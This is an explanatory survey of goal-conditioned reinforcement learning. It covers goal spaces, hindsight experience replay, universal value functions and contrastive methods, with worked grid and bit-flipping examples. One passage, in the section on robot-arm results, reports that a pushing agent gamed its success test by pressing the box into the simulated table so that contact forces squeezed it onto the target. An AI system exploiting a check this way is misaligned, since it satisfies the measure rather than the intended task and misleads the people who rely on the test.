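# Goal-conditioned policies in reinforcement learning: what counts as a goal, who sets it and how it is represented

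## What a goal-conditioned policy is

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, using a numerical signal of how well it is doing. In the simplest case, the program learns one task, such as walking to the door of a room. A goal-conditioned policy is a learned rule for acting that takes a goal as an extra input, so the same network can walk to the door or the window, depending on which the input names. The survey *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Zhu and Zhang, 2022) lists several kinds of goal, including target positions, camera images, sentences and even a total score to be reached. What counts as a goal, who chooses it and how it is represented are separate decisions.

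### From one aim to many

The agent is the learner, and the environment is whatever it acts on. The state, s, is the full situation of the environment at one moment, while the observation, o, is the part of it that reaches the agent. The two can differ a good deal. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) gives the example of an image of a door, which may fit many places in a building, each of which calls for a different action. When the observation reveals the full state, o and s are the same, and most formal definitions assume this case and write s for both.

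At each step the agent takes an action, a, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a single number that scores the step. A run from a starting state to an end is an episode, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Later rewards usually count for less, because each step of delay multiplies them by a discount factor γ a little below 1. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 after 15 steps and 0.84 after 17, so a quicker route scores higher.

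A policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state. A value function, V(s), gives the return the agent can expect from state s onward. The Q-function, Q(s,a), gives the expected return from s if the agent takes action a first. An agent with a good Q-function can act by picking the action with the highest Q-value.

All of these quantities are defined for one reward function, so they are specific to one aim. If the agent is rewarded for reaching the north door, the learned values measure how soon it will get there and are of little use for reaching the south door. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a|o,g), removes this restriction by taking the goal g as an argument. The value functions take the same argument and become V(s,g) and Q(s,a,g). The goal that the policy receives while it acts is called the commanded goal, and in the standard set-up it stays fixed for the whole episode.

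### The goal-augmented decision process

The usual mathematical model of a reinforcement-learning problem is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution over starting states, a reward function, a discount factor, and transition probabilities that depend only on the present state and action. Liu and colleagues turn it into a goal-augmented process by adding three things. The goal space G is the set of all goals that the policy can receive. The goal distribution p_g says how often each of them comes up. The map φ takes a state and returns the goal which that state achieves. The reward then depends on the goal as well, r(s,a,g), and training looks for the policy that maximises

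J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ, g) ],

where the average runs over goals drawn from p_g as well as over the chances of the environment and the policy.

The map φ determines which parts of a state count toward the goal. The state of a robot arm at a table includes joint angles, velocities and the position of a block. If the goals are block positions, φ keeps only the block's position, so every state with the block in the right place counts, regardless of what the arm is doing. Success then means that φ(s′), the achieved goal after the action, lies within a tolerance ε of g. This formula is still commonly used. For example, *ACDC* (2026), a paper on robotic manipulation, sets the reward to 0 inside the tolerance and −1 outside it. Such a reward is sparse, because it changes only when the agent reaches the goal. The reward could instead depend on closeness to the goal, but Liu and colleagues warn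 that this creates traps wherever the route to the goal first leads away from it.

### A goal as a pair

On its face, an element of G is a symbol or a list of numbers. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) defines a goal more fully, as a pair g = (z_g, R_g). Here z_g is a compact encoding of the goal that the network takes as input, and R_g is a goal-achievement function that measures whether or how far the agent has met the goal.

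A goal needs both an encoding and a function that judges whether the agent has achieved it. Without the function, the encoding (3, 4) could mean that the agent should stop in the cell at row 3, column 4, pass through it, or keep out of it. No record of the agent's behaviour could settle whether it had succeeded, so training would have nothing to reward. Without the encoding, the agent's behaviour can still be scored, but the policy has no input that tells it which of many functions is being used to score it, so it must behave the same way for all of them.

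A goal's representation and its achievement function can also vary independently. The number 3 and the sentence "go to the third row" can stand for the same test. A photograph of a tidy kitchen can go with a strict test, under which every pixel must match, or with a lenient one that looks only at the table. Combining φ with a tolerance is one convenient way to define the achievement function for a whole goal space at once, and it suits goals that are positions. Colas and colleagues allow more, since they treat a goal as a set of constraints on one state or on several consecutive states, but then somebody has to write the test or learn it. Sigaud remarks in the lecture slides *GCRL* that working out which goal an agent has achieved can be as hard as defining a reward function.

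### One grid, three goal spaces

In a simple example, an agent moves one cell at a time up, down, left or right on a five-by-five grid. The state is the cell it occupies. This setup does not determine the agent's goals, and a designer could choose any of the following.

| A goal is | Number of goals | A possible encoding | The agent succeeds when | Goals that one cell satisfies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
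| a cell | 25 | row and column | it stands in that cell | 1 |
| a row | 5 | row number | it stands anywhere in that row | 1 |
| any non-empty set of cells | 2²⁵ − 1 = 33,554,431 | 25 bits, one for each cell | it stands in any cell of the set | 2²⁴ = 16,777,216 |

Suppose the agent starts in the top left corner, at row 1, column 1, and gets a reward of 1 for success, with γ = 0.9. If the goal is the bottom right cell, the shortest route takes eight moves and the value of the starting state is 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. If the goal is the bottom row, four moves are enough and the value is about 0.66. If the goal is a set of two cells, the bottom right one and the one just to the agent's right, one move is enough and the value is 0.9. The best first move is down for the row, right for the two-cell set, and either of these for the corner cell. The observation is the same in all three cases, so a policy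 without g could not distinguish between them.

When goals are cells, φ is the identity, and when they are rows, φ keeps the row number and drops the column. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, give almost the same example, with points on a plane and goals that fix only the x coordinate. The third goal space is harder to handle because each cell satisfies nearly 17 million goals and φ can return only one. Andrychowicz and colleagues require only that one can find *some* goal that a given state satisfies, so φ could return the set containing just that cell. But an agent standing in one cell of a ten-cell goal would then fail the test φ(s) = g, so the test has to be whether φ(s) is a subset of g. Matthews, Jackson and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once*, observe that most existing benchmarks avoid this problem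 by using goals for which each state has exactly one match.

The goal distribution also matters, because an average success rate over goals means little unless one knows which goals were included. If the designer draws sets of cells uniformly, the average set has about 12.5 cells, and the agent starts inside its goal in half of all episodes. Only 25 of the 33.5 million sets consist of a single cell, so a policy that could not find a particular cell could still achieve a very high J(π).

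### Is the goal just more observation?

Formally, goal-conditioned reinforcement learning is ordinary reinforcement learning. Appending the goal g to the observation and treating the result as the state turns the goal-augmented process into a plain Markov decision process, to which any standard algorithm applies. Programmers do this in practice. For example, the algorithm of Andrychowicz and colleagues joins the state and the goal into one input vector.

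What the relabelling hides is a fact about how the world works. The commanded goal influences which actions the agent picks, but once it has picked one, the goal has no further influence on what happens. Rauber, Mutz and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight policy gradients*, state this as a condition on probabilities: given the present state and action, the next state is independent of the goal. The probability of a whole trajectory under goal g is then

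p(τ|g) = p(s₁) Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ,g) p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ,aₜ),

and g appears in the policy's factor only. The environment's factor is the same for every goal.

Suppose the agent on the grid is told to reach the bottom right corner and steps from row 1, column 1 to row 1, column 2. The result of that step doesn't depend on the goal, so the agent can also use it to learn about other goals by recomputing the reward for each. The step reaches the goal "row 1, column 2", moves closer to "row 1, column 5" and moves away from "row 5, column 1". An algorithm that treats the joined vector of state and goal as one opaque state has no basis for reusing the step this way. It treats the same cell under two different goals as two different states, and experience in one carries over to the other only as far as the network happens to generalise. Hindsight relabelling, which reuses recorded experience as if another goal had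 been commanded, depends on knowing that changing the goal changes the reward but not where a step leads.

Reusing recorded steps under a different goal requires three things. First, the reward function must be available for goals that nobody commanded. In the traditional problem, as Colas and colleagues note, the agent receives rewards for the steps it takes but has no access to the function that produces them. Second, the learning method must be able to learn from actions chosen for some other purpose. Q-learning can do this by design. For methods that adjust the policy directly, Rauber and colleagues weight the recorded rewards by how much more or less likely the actions would have been under the substitute goal. Third, the commanded goal must affect what happens only through the agent's actions. If a bystander hears the command and clears a path, the recorded steps depend on that goal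 in another way, and replaying them under a different goal would be a mistake.

The same condition separates multi-goal learning from multi-task learning. As Murphy and Colas et al. both use the terms, tasks may differ in any part of the decision process, including how the world responds to actions, while goals within one environment differ only in what earns reward. For example, learning to walk on ice and learning to walk on carpet are two tasks for a robot, whereas reaching one end of a carpet and reaching the other are two goals.

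### Kaelbling's table and universal value functions

The idea is more than thirty years old. Kaelbling (1993), in *Learning to Achieve Goals*, introduced an algorithm called DG learning, for problems in which the target keeps changing. Her companion paper, Kaelbling, in *Hierarchical Learning in Stochastic Domains*, gives the details, with a delivery robot that takes new orders as the motivating case. DG learning has no reward function at all. It keeps a table DG(s,a,g) with the expected number of steps from s to g if the agent begins with action a and then acts as well as possible. After each move to a new state s′ it updates the entry:

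DG(s,a,g) ← (1 − α) DG(s,a,g) + α (1 + minₐ′ DG(s′,a′,g)).

The new estimate is a weighted average of the old estimate and one step plus the lowest estimate from the state the agent has just reached. The learning rate α sets the weights. To act, the agent looks up its current state and goal and takes the action with the lowest estimate.

Kaelbling notes that the goal in this formula "is relevant only for bookkeeping purposes", so she had the agent repeat the update for every possible g after each move, whichever goal it was pursuing. This all-goals updating helps when the goal changes, though it doesn't speed up learning for the current goal. In her experiments with changing goals, the method needed about a tenth of the data that conventional Q-learning did.

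The weakness of this approach is its table, which needs 25 × 4 × 25 = 2,500 entries for the 5 by 5 grid when goals are single cells. If goals can be arbitrary sets of cells, the table needs about 3.4 billion entries, and each must be learned separately even though the sets overlap heavily. Later work kept the principle but replaced the table with neural networks. For instance, Veeriah, Oh and Singh updated many goals from each step, instead of all of them, in *Many-Goals Reinforcement Learning* (2018).

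In *Universal Value Function Approximators*, Schaul, Horgan and colleagues (2015) supplied the form that most later systems use. They trained a single function V(s,g;θ), with one set of adjustable parameters θ for all states and goals. They reasoned that goals have structure just as states do, so the values for reaching two neighbouring targets should be similar, and a network can exploit this. They tried two designs. One concatenates the state and the goal at the input. The other passes them through separate networks to produce two short vectors, then combines these, for example by a dot product. The second design allowed them to train in two stages, first factorising the table of known values into state vectors and goal vectors, then training each network to produce its own set. This was about ten times faster than training the whole function at once.

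This approach is attractive because it can generalise to goals that never occurred in training. In a small grid world with deadly lava cells, Schaul and colleagues trained on a random half of the possible goal states and obtained useful behaviour on the other half. In a maze of four rooms, they trained on goals in three rooms, and the resulting values led the agent to goals in the fourth. These tests were easier than they might have been because the training data contained correct values, which an agent would normally have to estimate. The fourth room was also new only as a place for goals, since the training data already included its cells as states the agent could occupy. Still, Kaelbling's table could not have generalised this way, because an entry for an untried goal keeps its starting value.

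### Where the goal comes from

Schaul and colleagues say they sidestep "the thorny issue of where goals come from, and how they are represented". The notation π(a|o,g) also leaves the issue open, because the policy works the same way whoever supplies g. Sigaud, in *Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the goal setter, which supplies g, from the goal solver, which is the goal-conditioned policy and tries to reach g.

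A person may set the goal by typing an instruction or marking a spot on a map. During training, goals more often come from a fixed distribution chosen by the experimenter, as when Matthews and colleagues draw each episode's goal uniformly from a finite list. In both cases the goals are pre-specified, because they come from outside the agent. An agent may also set its own goals, and one that learns to reach them is called autotelic.

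One part of an agent can also set goals for another. In Kaelbling's hierarchical algorithm for crossing a large grid, the upper level uses a shortest-path calculation to find a chain of landmarks toward the target, then gives the low-level controller the next landmark as a temporary goal. The algorithm learned faster at first than plain DG learning but settled on somewhat longer routes. In other systems, the upper level is a policy that has learned which goals to set.

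*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (Taylor-Davies, Bramley and Lucas, 2026) presents a recent example, GRILL, built for agents that meet unfamiliar teammates. One of the paper's two test environments is a grid with apples, oranges and plums. Some fruit takes two agents to collect, and the teammate may not want the same kind of fruit as the agent, so the agent has to judge whether to join in or work alone.

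This work defines a goal, unusually, as a set of transitions (triples of state, action and next state) together with the reward for making one of them. For "collect apples", the set contains every transition in which an agent beside an apple takes the action "collect" and the apple disappears. This goal is hard to express with a map from states to goals, because an agent standing in an empty patch of grid may or may not have just collected an apple.

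The goal given to the network is a discrete label that the system learns by watching other agents. Taylor-Davies and colleagues recorded the observations and actions of simple hand-written agents and cut the record into stretches, each devoted to one goal. An encoder network compresses each stretch into one label. Given this label, one decoder must predict each action from the current observation, and another must predict the final observation from the first. The system isn't told the agents' goals, but the labels come to represent them because a goal is the most useful thing to know when predicting what an agent will do next. The researchers then keep only the action decoder, which is a goal-conditioned policy π(a|o,g) learned by imitation, without reward. A high-level policy then learns by ordinary reinforcement learning which label to give the decoder in each situation. This division makes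 sense because every agent picks an apple the same way, but whether to go for apples depends on the agent's own preferences and on which other agents are present.

In Colas and colleagues' pair, the label is an encoding with no achievement function of its own, so there is no test of whether the low-level policy has carried out label 3. The environment rewards the agent for collecting valued fruit, and this reward trains only the choice among labels. The high-level policy therefore picks the goals, but it does so to serve an end that the experimenters fixed.

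Taylor-Davies and colleagues compared GRILL with three other methods over 20 training runs each. In the fruit world, GRILL earned clearly higher returns than the others and pursued worthwhile goals, those both rewarding and achievable, more than 90% of the time. In the other world, two agents must meet on a corner tile to earn the full reward, while a tile in the centre gives a smaller reward to an agent that goes there alone. The methods performed nearly equally in that world whenever the agents shared a goal. GRILL was also biased toward working alone, and in the fruit world it missed beneficial chances to cooperate slightly more often than the other methods did. Both worlds were small, fully visible grids with a single teammate, and the low-level policy learned from recordings beforehand and did not improve afterwards.

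## Target positions for a robot arm: hindsight experience replay

A point in space is one of the simplest goals a policy can receive. In 2017 Andrychowicz and colleagues, then at OpenAI, trained a simulated robot arm to bring an object to whatever point they specified. The method they introduced, hindsight experience replay, is still the most common form of relabelling.

The robot was a simulated Fetch arm with seven joints and a two-fingered gripper. It had three tasks. In pushing, a box lay on the table and the fingers were locked, so the arm could only shove or roll it. In sliding, the target was out of the arm's reach, so the arm had to hit a puck with the right force for friction to stop it there. In pick-and-place, the target was in the air.

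Here φ keeps the object's three coordinates and discards the rest of the state. For the reported results, the tolerance ε was 7 cm in pushing and pick-and-place and 20 cm in sliding; the box was 5 cm wide. The goal is therefore a region of state space, containing every state in which the object is within ε of the target position. A box lying on its side within that distance meets the goal, because φ ignores orientation. A puck sliding across the target also meets it momentarily, although the final evaluation checked only the last step of each episode.

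A random number generator generated the targets. For pushing, they lay within a 30 cm square under the gripper's starting position, and for pick-and-place they also had a height between 10 and 45 cm. A line of code checked whether the object had reached the target, using the object's exact position from the simulator. The policy network received the goal as three numbers giving the target's position relative to the object. Its other inputs were the gripper's position, the object's position relative to the gripper and the gap between the fingers.

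### Why failed episodes teach almost nothing

The reward applies the success test at every step:

r(s,a,g) = 0 if |φ(s′) − g| ≤ ε, and −1 otherwise.

An untrained arm mostly moves through empty air. In nearly all early episodes, each of the 50 steps earns a reward of −1. Reinforcement learning works by comparing actions, but here a push that leaves the box 8 cm from the target scores the same as no push at all. With the discount factor of 0.98 that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, the estimated value of every action in every state drifts toward −1/(1 − 0.98) = −50, which gives the policy no basis for choosing one action over another.

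The learning signal stays weak far from the goal even after some successes. Zhang (2026), in *Improving Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning via Selective Reward Stimulation*, analyses how information about success spreads backward through the value estimates. If the agent stays at the goal once it arrives, a state k steps away is worth γᵏ⁻¹ more than a state k + 1 steps away. With γ = 0.98, that difference is 0.83 at ten steps but only 0.018 at 200 steps, on a scale from −50 to 0. A small error in the network's estimates can hide a difference of 0.018.

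### Replaying an episode under another goal

Andrychowicz and colleagues compare the situation to hockey practice. A player who misses the net to the right has learned how to score in a net that stands further to the right. Their algorithm turns this into a procedure:

1. Draw a goal g and a starting state, run the current policy with some random noise added, and record the episode.
2. Store each step (s, a, r, s′) together with g.
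3. For each step, pick a few goals g′ that the agent achieved later in the same episode, by applying φ to later states.
4. Recompute the step's reward under each g′, and store the step again with g′ in place of g.
5. Draw random batches from the store, original and relabelled steps alike, and update the networks.

The last step needs an off-policy algorithm, one that can learn from actions that a different policy chose. The robot arm experiments used deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), which trains two networks. The critic estimates Q(s,a,g), and the actor (the policy) learns to output the action with the highest estimate. For a relabelled step, training moves the critic's estimate toward r′ + γQ(s′, π(s′,g′), g′), where r′ is the recomputed reward.

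A toy problem from the same paper shows the effect. The state is a row of n bits, each action flips one bit, and the goal is a particular setting of the bits. Suppose there are three bits, the agent starts at 000, the commanded goal is 111, and four moves take the agent to 101.

| Move | Before | Bit flipped | After | Reward under 111 | Reward under 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000 | first | 100 | −1 | −1 |
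| 2 | 100 | second | 110 | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 110 | second | 100 | −1 | −1 |
| 4 | 100 | third | 101 | −1 | 0 |

The four rewards are identical when the goal is 111, but when the goal is 101 the last one is higher, and Q-learning can work back from it. If reaching the goal ends the task, flipping the third bit at 100 has a value of 0. Flipping the second bit at 110 leads back to 100, so its value is −1. Flipping the second bit at 100 leads to 110, so its value is −1 + 0.98 × (−1) = −1.98. The agent tried both moves at 100, and the values now show that flipping the third bit is better. Choosing that move on the first visit to 100 would have taken the agent from 000 to 101 in two moves, a route it never took.

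None of this directly shows how to reach 111, so the method relies on the network to generalise. After enough relabelled episodes, the pattern that fits the data is to flip whichever bits differ between the state and the goal, which also works for 111.

With n bits there are 2ⁿ possible goals, so reaching the goal by luck quickly becomes very unlikely as n grows. Andrychowicz and colleagues found that a deep Q-network, a standard algorithm for problems with a short list of actions, solved the task only up to 13 bits, or 8,192 states. With hindsight relabelling it solved the task up to 50 bits, or about 10¹⁵ states. In Rauber and colleagues' own comparison, the plain network failed to learn even with 8 bits, but with relabelling it learned at both sizes they tried, 8 and 16 bits. The number of bits at which the plain network fails evidently depends on the implementation.

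The toy problem is easier for the method in one way, because every action changes the achieved goal. A robot arm can move for 50 steps without touching the box. The achieved goal is then always the box's starting position, so every relabelled reward is 0 and the episode is as uninformative as when every reward was −1. Relabelling begins to help with moving the box only after the arm has hit it by accident.

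### Results with the arm

In simulation, DDPG alone solved none of the three tasks. Adding a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states led to some progress on sliding but none on the other two. DDPG with relabelling solved all three almost perfectly, on average over five training runs. Relabelling also helped when the target was the same in every episode, but learning was faster when the targets varied. Andrychowicz and colleagues therefore advise training on many goals even when only one matters.

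Two details qualify the claim that sparse rewards were enough. In pick-and-place, half of the training episodes began with the box already in the gripper, though the researchers later found that this was unnecessary if some of the targets lay on the table. In pushing, the agent learned to press the box into the simulated table, whose contact forces then squeezed it out onto the target. The success test depended only on the box's coordinates, so this counted as success, and the researchers had to add a penalty for pushing objects into each other.

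They also compared four ways of choosing the substitute goals:

- *final*: the goal achieved at the end of the episode
- *future*: k goals achieved later in the same episode than the step in question
- *episode*: k goals from anywhere in the same episode
- *random*: k goals achieved at any time in training

Every strategy except *random* solved pushing and pick-and-place almost perfectly. Only *future* solved sliding almost perfectly, and it worked best with k at 4 or 8. At k = 4, four fifths of the stored steps are relabelled. Above 8, the results got worse because too little of the data was about the goals the agent was given.

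For the trial on a physical robot, a separate network estimated the box's position from a camera image. The pick-and-place policy succeeded in two of five attempts. It had been trained on exact positions and failed when the estimates were slightly off, so the researchers retrained it with random errors of about 1 cm added to its observations. It then succeeded in all five attempts. This is weak evidence, since a policy with a 55% success rate would succeed in all five attempts about once in every twenty sets of five. The camera was used only at the start of each attempt. After that, the policy ran in the simulator, and the real arm copied the simulated arm's joint angles. The trial therefore showed that the planned movements worked on a real arm, but not that the policy could react if a real box slipped.

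In *Multi-Goal Reinforcement Learning*, Plappert, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2018) turned these tasks into a public benchmark with a tolerance of 5 cm. They added a task in which the gripper itself must reach a point, and they warn that it is so easy that partly broken programs sometimes learn it. They also added a simulated human-like hand with 24 joints, for which φ varies considerably from task to task. When the fingertips must touch targets, the goal is 15 numbers, three for each finger. When the hand must turn a block, the goal is a position and a rotation, with tolerances of 1 cm and 0.1 radians. When it must turn a pen, the test ignores rotation about the pen's long axis. DDPG with relabelling learned at least partly successful policies for all the hand tasks but did not fully solve the pen task.

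### When distance misleads

An obvious alternative is to reward the agent for closeness to the goal, for example with −|φ(s′) − g|², so that every step gives it information. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards and found that DDPG solved none of the three tasks with any of them, with or without relabelling. They suggest two reasons. First, these rewards differ from the measure of success, which is whether the object ends up within the tolerance. Second, a clumsy push usually moves the box the wrong way and lowers the reward, so in some runs the agent learned not to touch the box.

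On the 2018 benchmark, however, Plappert and colleagues found that DDPG with relabelling could learn from distance rewards, though less well than from sparse ones. They argue that a critic for sparse rewards only has to distinguish success from failure, whereas a critic for distance rewards has to reproduce a complicated function of positions and rotations. They add that a distance reward favours moving straight toward the goal, when it may be better to get a proper grip first. Without relabelling, distance rewards were usually easier to learn from than sparse ones.

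An obstacle makes the problem worse. Suppose the box sits against a wall, the target is 20 cm away on the other side, and the nearest end of the wall is 15 cm to the left. To get around the wall, the arm must first push the box 15 cm left, which increases its distance to the target to √(20² + 15²) = 25 cm and lowers the squared-distance reward from −400 to −625. Every small policy change that begins this detour lowers the reward, so a learner that proceeds by small improvements leaves the box where it is. The sparse reward doesn't fall during the detour, because every position outside the tolerance earns −1.

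*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) tested this with a point moving through a maze. An agent rewarded for being close to the goal failed in all five runs, each time settling in a corridor that was near the goal but did not lead there. An agent trained with a sparse reward and hindsight relabelling reached the goal in only one run of five, because the places it happened to visit were too far from the target for what it learned there to carry over. A sparse reward avoids drawing the agent into such dead ends, but it does not provide the exploration needed to find the way around.

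Trott and colleagues kept the distance reward but stopped it from trapping the agent short of the goal. They ran two episodes from the same start toward the same goal, and rewarded each for ending close to the goal and far from where the other ended. If both got stuck in the same corridor, each lowered the other's reward for ending there. This method found the goal in all five runs. For learning from fixed recordings, Zhang proposes adding reward only at intermediate states that a learned value function rates as progress toward the goal. Moving away from the target can count as progress if the value function has learned that the route goes that way.

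### Imitating whatever reached the goal

Relabelling also allows a simpler kind of learning, with no value function and no reward. Ghosh, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Reach Goals via Iterated Supervised Learning*, start from the observation that any episode is a successful demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended. Their algorithm, goal-conditioned supervised learning, runs the current policy, takes every pair of an earlier and a later state in the episode, and trains the policy to predict the action taken at the earlier one. In symbols, it maximises

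log π(aₜ | sₜ, g = sₜ₊ₕ, h),

where h is the number of steps between the two states. A 50-step episode yields 1,225 such examples. The improved policy then collects new episodes, and the cycle repeats.

The three-bit episode shows how this differs from Q-learning. At 100, with 101 as the relabelled goal, the agent flipped the second bit when three moves remained and the third bit when one remained. The supervised method copies both actions. This is correct for its objective, which is to maximise the probability of being at the goal when time runs out, not to get there quickly. Each move must flip a bit, so an agent with three moves left has to waste two of them. A policy that does not take h as an input, however, learns from the same data to choose between the two actions at random. Ghosh and colleagues nevertheless found that policies without h performed well and that the learned routes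 were fairly direct.

They prove that the method maximises a lower bound on the true objective J(π), the probability of ending at the goal:

J(π) ≥ J_GCSL(π) − 4T(T − 1)α² + C.

J_GCSL is the imitation objective, T is the episode length, C is a constant, and α measures how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data. The guarantee is weak for long episodes. With T = 50, the penalty is 9,800α², which exceeds 1, the highest possible probability, once α passes about 0.01. A second theorem is more reassuring for environments without randomness. If the data-collecting policy tries every action with some probability, the policy that best fits the relabelled data is also the best at reaching goals.

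In five simulated tasks, Ghosh and colleagues compared the supervised method with a later relative of DDPG that used hindsight relabelling, and with PPO, a widely used algorithm that learns only from fresh experience. The supervised method ended much closer to the goal in pushing and in manipulating an object with a robotic claw, and slightly closer in a lunar-landing game. PPO was slightly better at opening a door. The supervised method was also less sensitive to its settings across nine configurations. Its main weakness is exploration, because it imitates what the agent already does and finds new behaviour only through the randomness of its policy. When outcomes depend on chance, it can also imitate a bad action that happened to turn out well.

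### What relabelling assumes, and how researchers amend it

Hindsight experience replay depends on a computable φ and on a reward function that the program can evaluate for any goal. The 2018 benchmark provides both. Each observation includes the desired goal and the achieved goal, and the program can call the reward function with any achieved goal and any desired goal. Matthews and colleagues add that the usual method assumes a yes-or-no reward and exactly one achieved goal per state. They drop these assumptions and update on every goal at once.

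For a block on a simulated table, a formula can compute the achieved goal from the block's position. No such formula exists when the goal is a sentence, so *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to describe the failed attempt. *AgentHER* (2026) and *Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) relabel the failures of language models.

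In work on coordinate goals, relabelling is now more a standard component than a topic of its own. For example, in *Locally-Guided Actor-Critic*, Serris, Doncieux and Sigaud (2026) build all the methods they compare on hindsight relabelling and soft actor-critic, an off-policy algorithm that rewards some randomness in the policy. They address a problem that comes from φ itself. When each goal is only a position, an agent that has to pass through several in turn can reach one in a way that ruins the next, as when a hopping robot reaches a waypoint while toppling over. They therefore train the policy on the values of all the goals along a planned route, so that it learns to reach each one in a state from which it can continue.

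A goal that specifies too much causes the opposite trouble. Recent benchmarks for learning from recordings often let φ be the identity, so that relabelling demands the whole later state, including the position of the arm and the speed of every joint. Vélez García, Cazorla and Pomares (2026), in *Goal Sets, Not Goal States*, point out that a state which matches a goal exactly also belongs to many larger sets of acceptable states, and is evidence of how to reach any of them. They give the network a second input, a list q of zeros and ones that marks which coordinates count. Success then means that

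(1/‖q‖₀) Σᵢ qᵢ (s′ᵢ − gᵢ)² ≤ ε,

where ‖q‖₀ is the number of coordinates marked with a one. During training the program varies q, and at test time the user sets it. On tasks of moving cubes and other objects, averaged over five learning algorithms, success rose from 24.5% with whole-state goals to 55.0%. A φ fixed in advance to the right coordinates reached 60.6%, so the flexibility had a modest cost. In a maze where the state was only a position, all three approaches scored between 47% and 48%, which supports the explanation that irrelevant coordinates were to blame. The trained network could also switch between tests without retraining, though it still did poorly when asked to match a cube's position and orientation together.

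Other changes to the method address the case where the arm never touches the box. In *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, Romio, da Silva and colleagues (2026) trained a hierarchical agent, which has to learn several sub-policies and when to use each. With ordinary relabelling, its success rate on the Fetch object tasks stayed below 11%. They added a second kind of relabelled goal, which treats a place the gripper reached as if the object had been there, and a reward for bringing the gripper to the object. Success rose to as much as 90%. However, the extra reward is a hint from the designer about how to do the task, and hindsight relabelling was appealing in 2017 partly because it avoided such hints.

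Shen, Chuck and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Object Manipulation from Scratch via Contrastive Interaction*, change only which goals the program picks. Their agent learns by distinguishing states that followed an action from states that did not. The program more often picks later states in which the distance between robot and object is close to the distance at which they touch, which the designer has to supply, because contact is when the object's course changes. On a real air-hockey robot, the share of shots that sent the puck to the chosen target rose from 25% to 60%. *ACDC* instead selects whole episodes for replay. Early in training it favours episodes that achieved a wide variety of goals, then gradually gives more weight to those that ended near the commanded goal.

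## Target states in a maze: how much the encoding of the goal matters

For the robot arm, a designer decided in advance that only the object's position counted, and gave the policy that position as three numbers. When the goal is a complete state of the environment, nobody has to decide which parts of it count. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) uses such goals in a benchmark for offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recorded trajectories. The recordings contain no rewards, and the aim is to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible.

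In many of the benchmark's tasks, the agent steers a point, a four-legged "ant" with eight joints, or a humanoid with 21 joints through a maze. The longest ant routes take about 1,000 steps and the longest humanoid routes about 3,000. In the standard recordings, a noisy expert controller steers the body from one random place to another.

During training, the program draws goals from the recorded states, mostly by hindsight relabelling. For the final evaluation, the benchmark's designers fixed five pairs of start and goal in advance for each maze. The usual policy network receives the current state and the goal state joined into one list of numbers. For the ant, each state has 29 numbers, of which two give its position and the rest describe its body and movement. The evaluation program checks only the position, so an ant that reaches the goal position succeeds even if its pose differs from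 the one in the goal state.

Results depend heavily on the learning algorithm. On the large ant maze, GCIVL reached 16% of the goals, contrastive reinforcement learning reached 83%, and a hierarchical method that sets its own intermediate goals reached 91%. GCIVL learns a value function V(s,g) weighted toward the best outcomes in the recordings, then imitates the recorded actions, giving more weight to those that raised the value. Since all these methods learn from the same recordings, the weaker ones may fail because they receive the goal in an unhelpful form.

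### Near in coordinates, far in steps

Most of a raw goal state is irrelevant, which was also the problem in Vélez García and colleagues' cube tasks. The network has to learn from data that 27 of the ant's 29 numbers don't affect success. *Effect-Driven Skill Abstractions for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Kilic, Drexel and colleagues, 2026) re-encodes the agent's actions instead of its goals, but for the same reason it leaves joint angles and velocities out of what its skills must predict.

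The two numbers that do matter can also mislead when a wall stands in the way, as in the example of the box and its target. A more useful measure of nearness is temporal distance, the number of steps the best policy needs to get from s to g. With a single reward of 1 at the goal, γ = 0.9 and a best route of three steps, the value of the starting state is 0.9³ = 0.729. Taking the logarithm to base γ recovers the number of steps:

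d*(s,g) = log_γ V*(s,g),

where V* is the value under the best policy. Kaelbling's table held much the same quantity, counted in steps from the outset.

The definition gives the length of the shortest path when actions have deterministic outcomes. When outcomes depend on chance, the temporal distance differs from the average number of steps. If a teleporter takes the agent to the goal in one step half the time and in 20 steps otherwise, the average is 10.5 steps. The value is about 0.51 and the temporal distance is only about 6.4, because discounting gives more weight to the one-step outcome.

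### Learning which states tend to follow

Contrastive learning trains a network to tell pairs that belong together from pairs that do not. *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) showed that this training alone yields a Q-function if the right pairs are chosen.

The program takes a state and action (s,a) from a recorded trajectory and pairs them with a state g⁺ that came later in the same trajectory. It chooses how far ahead to look at random, and each extra step is less likely by a factor of γ. It also pairs (s,a) with a state g⁻ that came after some other, randomly chosen state and action. One network turns (s,a) into a vector u(s,a), another turns the goal into a vector v(g), and their dot product is the score f(s,a,g) = u(s,a)·v(g). Training maximises

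log σ(f(s,a,g⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s,a,g⁻))),

where σ is the logistic function, which converts a score into a probability that the pair is genuine. The score that does this best is

f*(s,a,g) = log [ p(g|s,a) / p(g) ].

Here p(g|s,a) is how often g follows (s,a), with later visits counting for less, and p(g) is how common g is among all later states. Suppose the north door makes up 1% of all later states, but 4% of those that follow a step north and 2% of those that follow a step east. The step north scores log 4 ≈ 1.39 and the step east scores log 2 ≈ 0.69, so the step north is better. The door's overall frequency changes both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't affect the choice. The policy learns to output the action with the highest score for the goal it receives.

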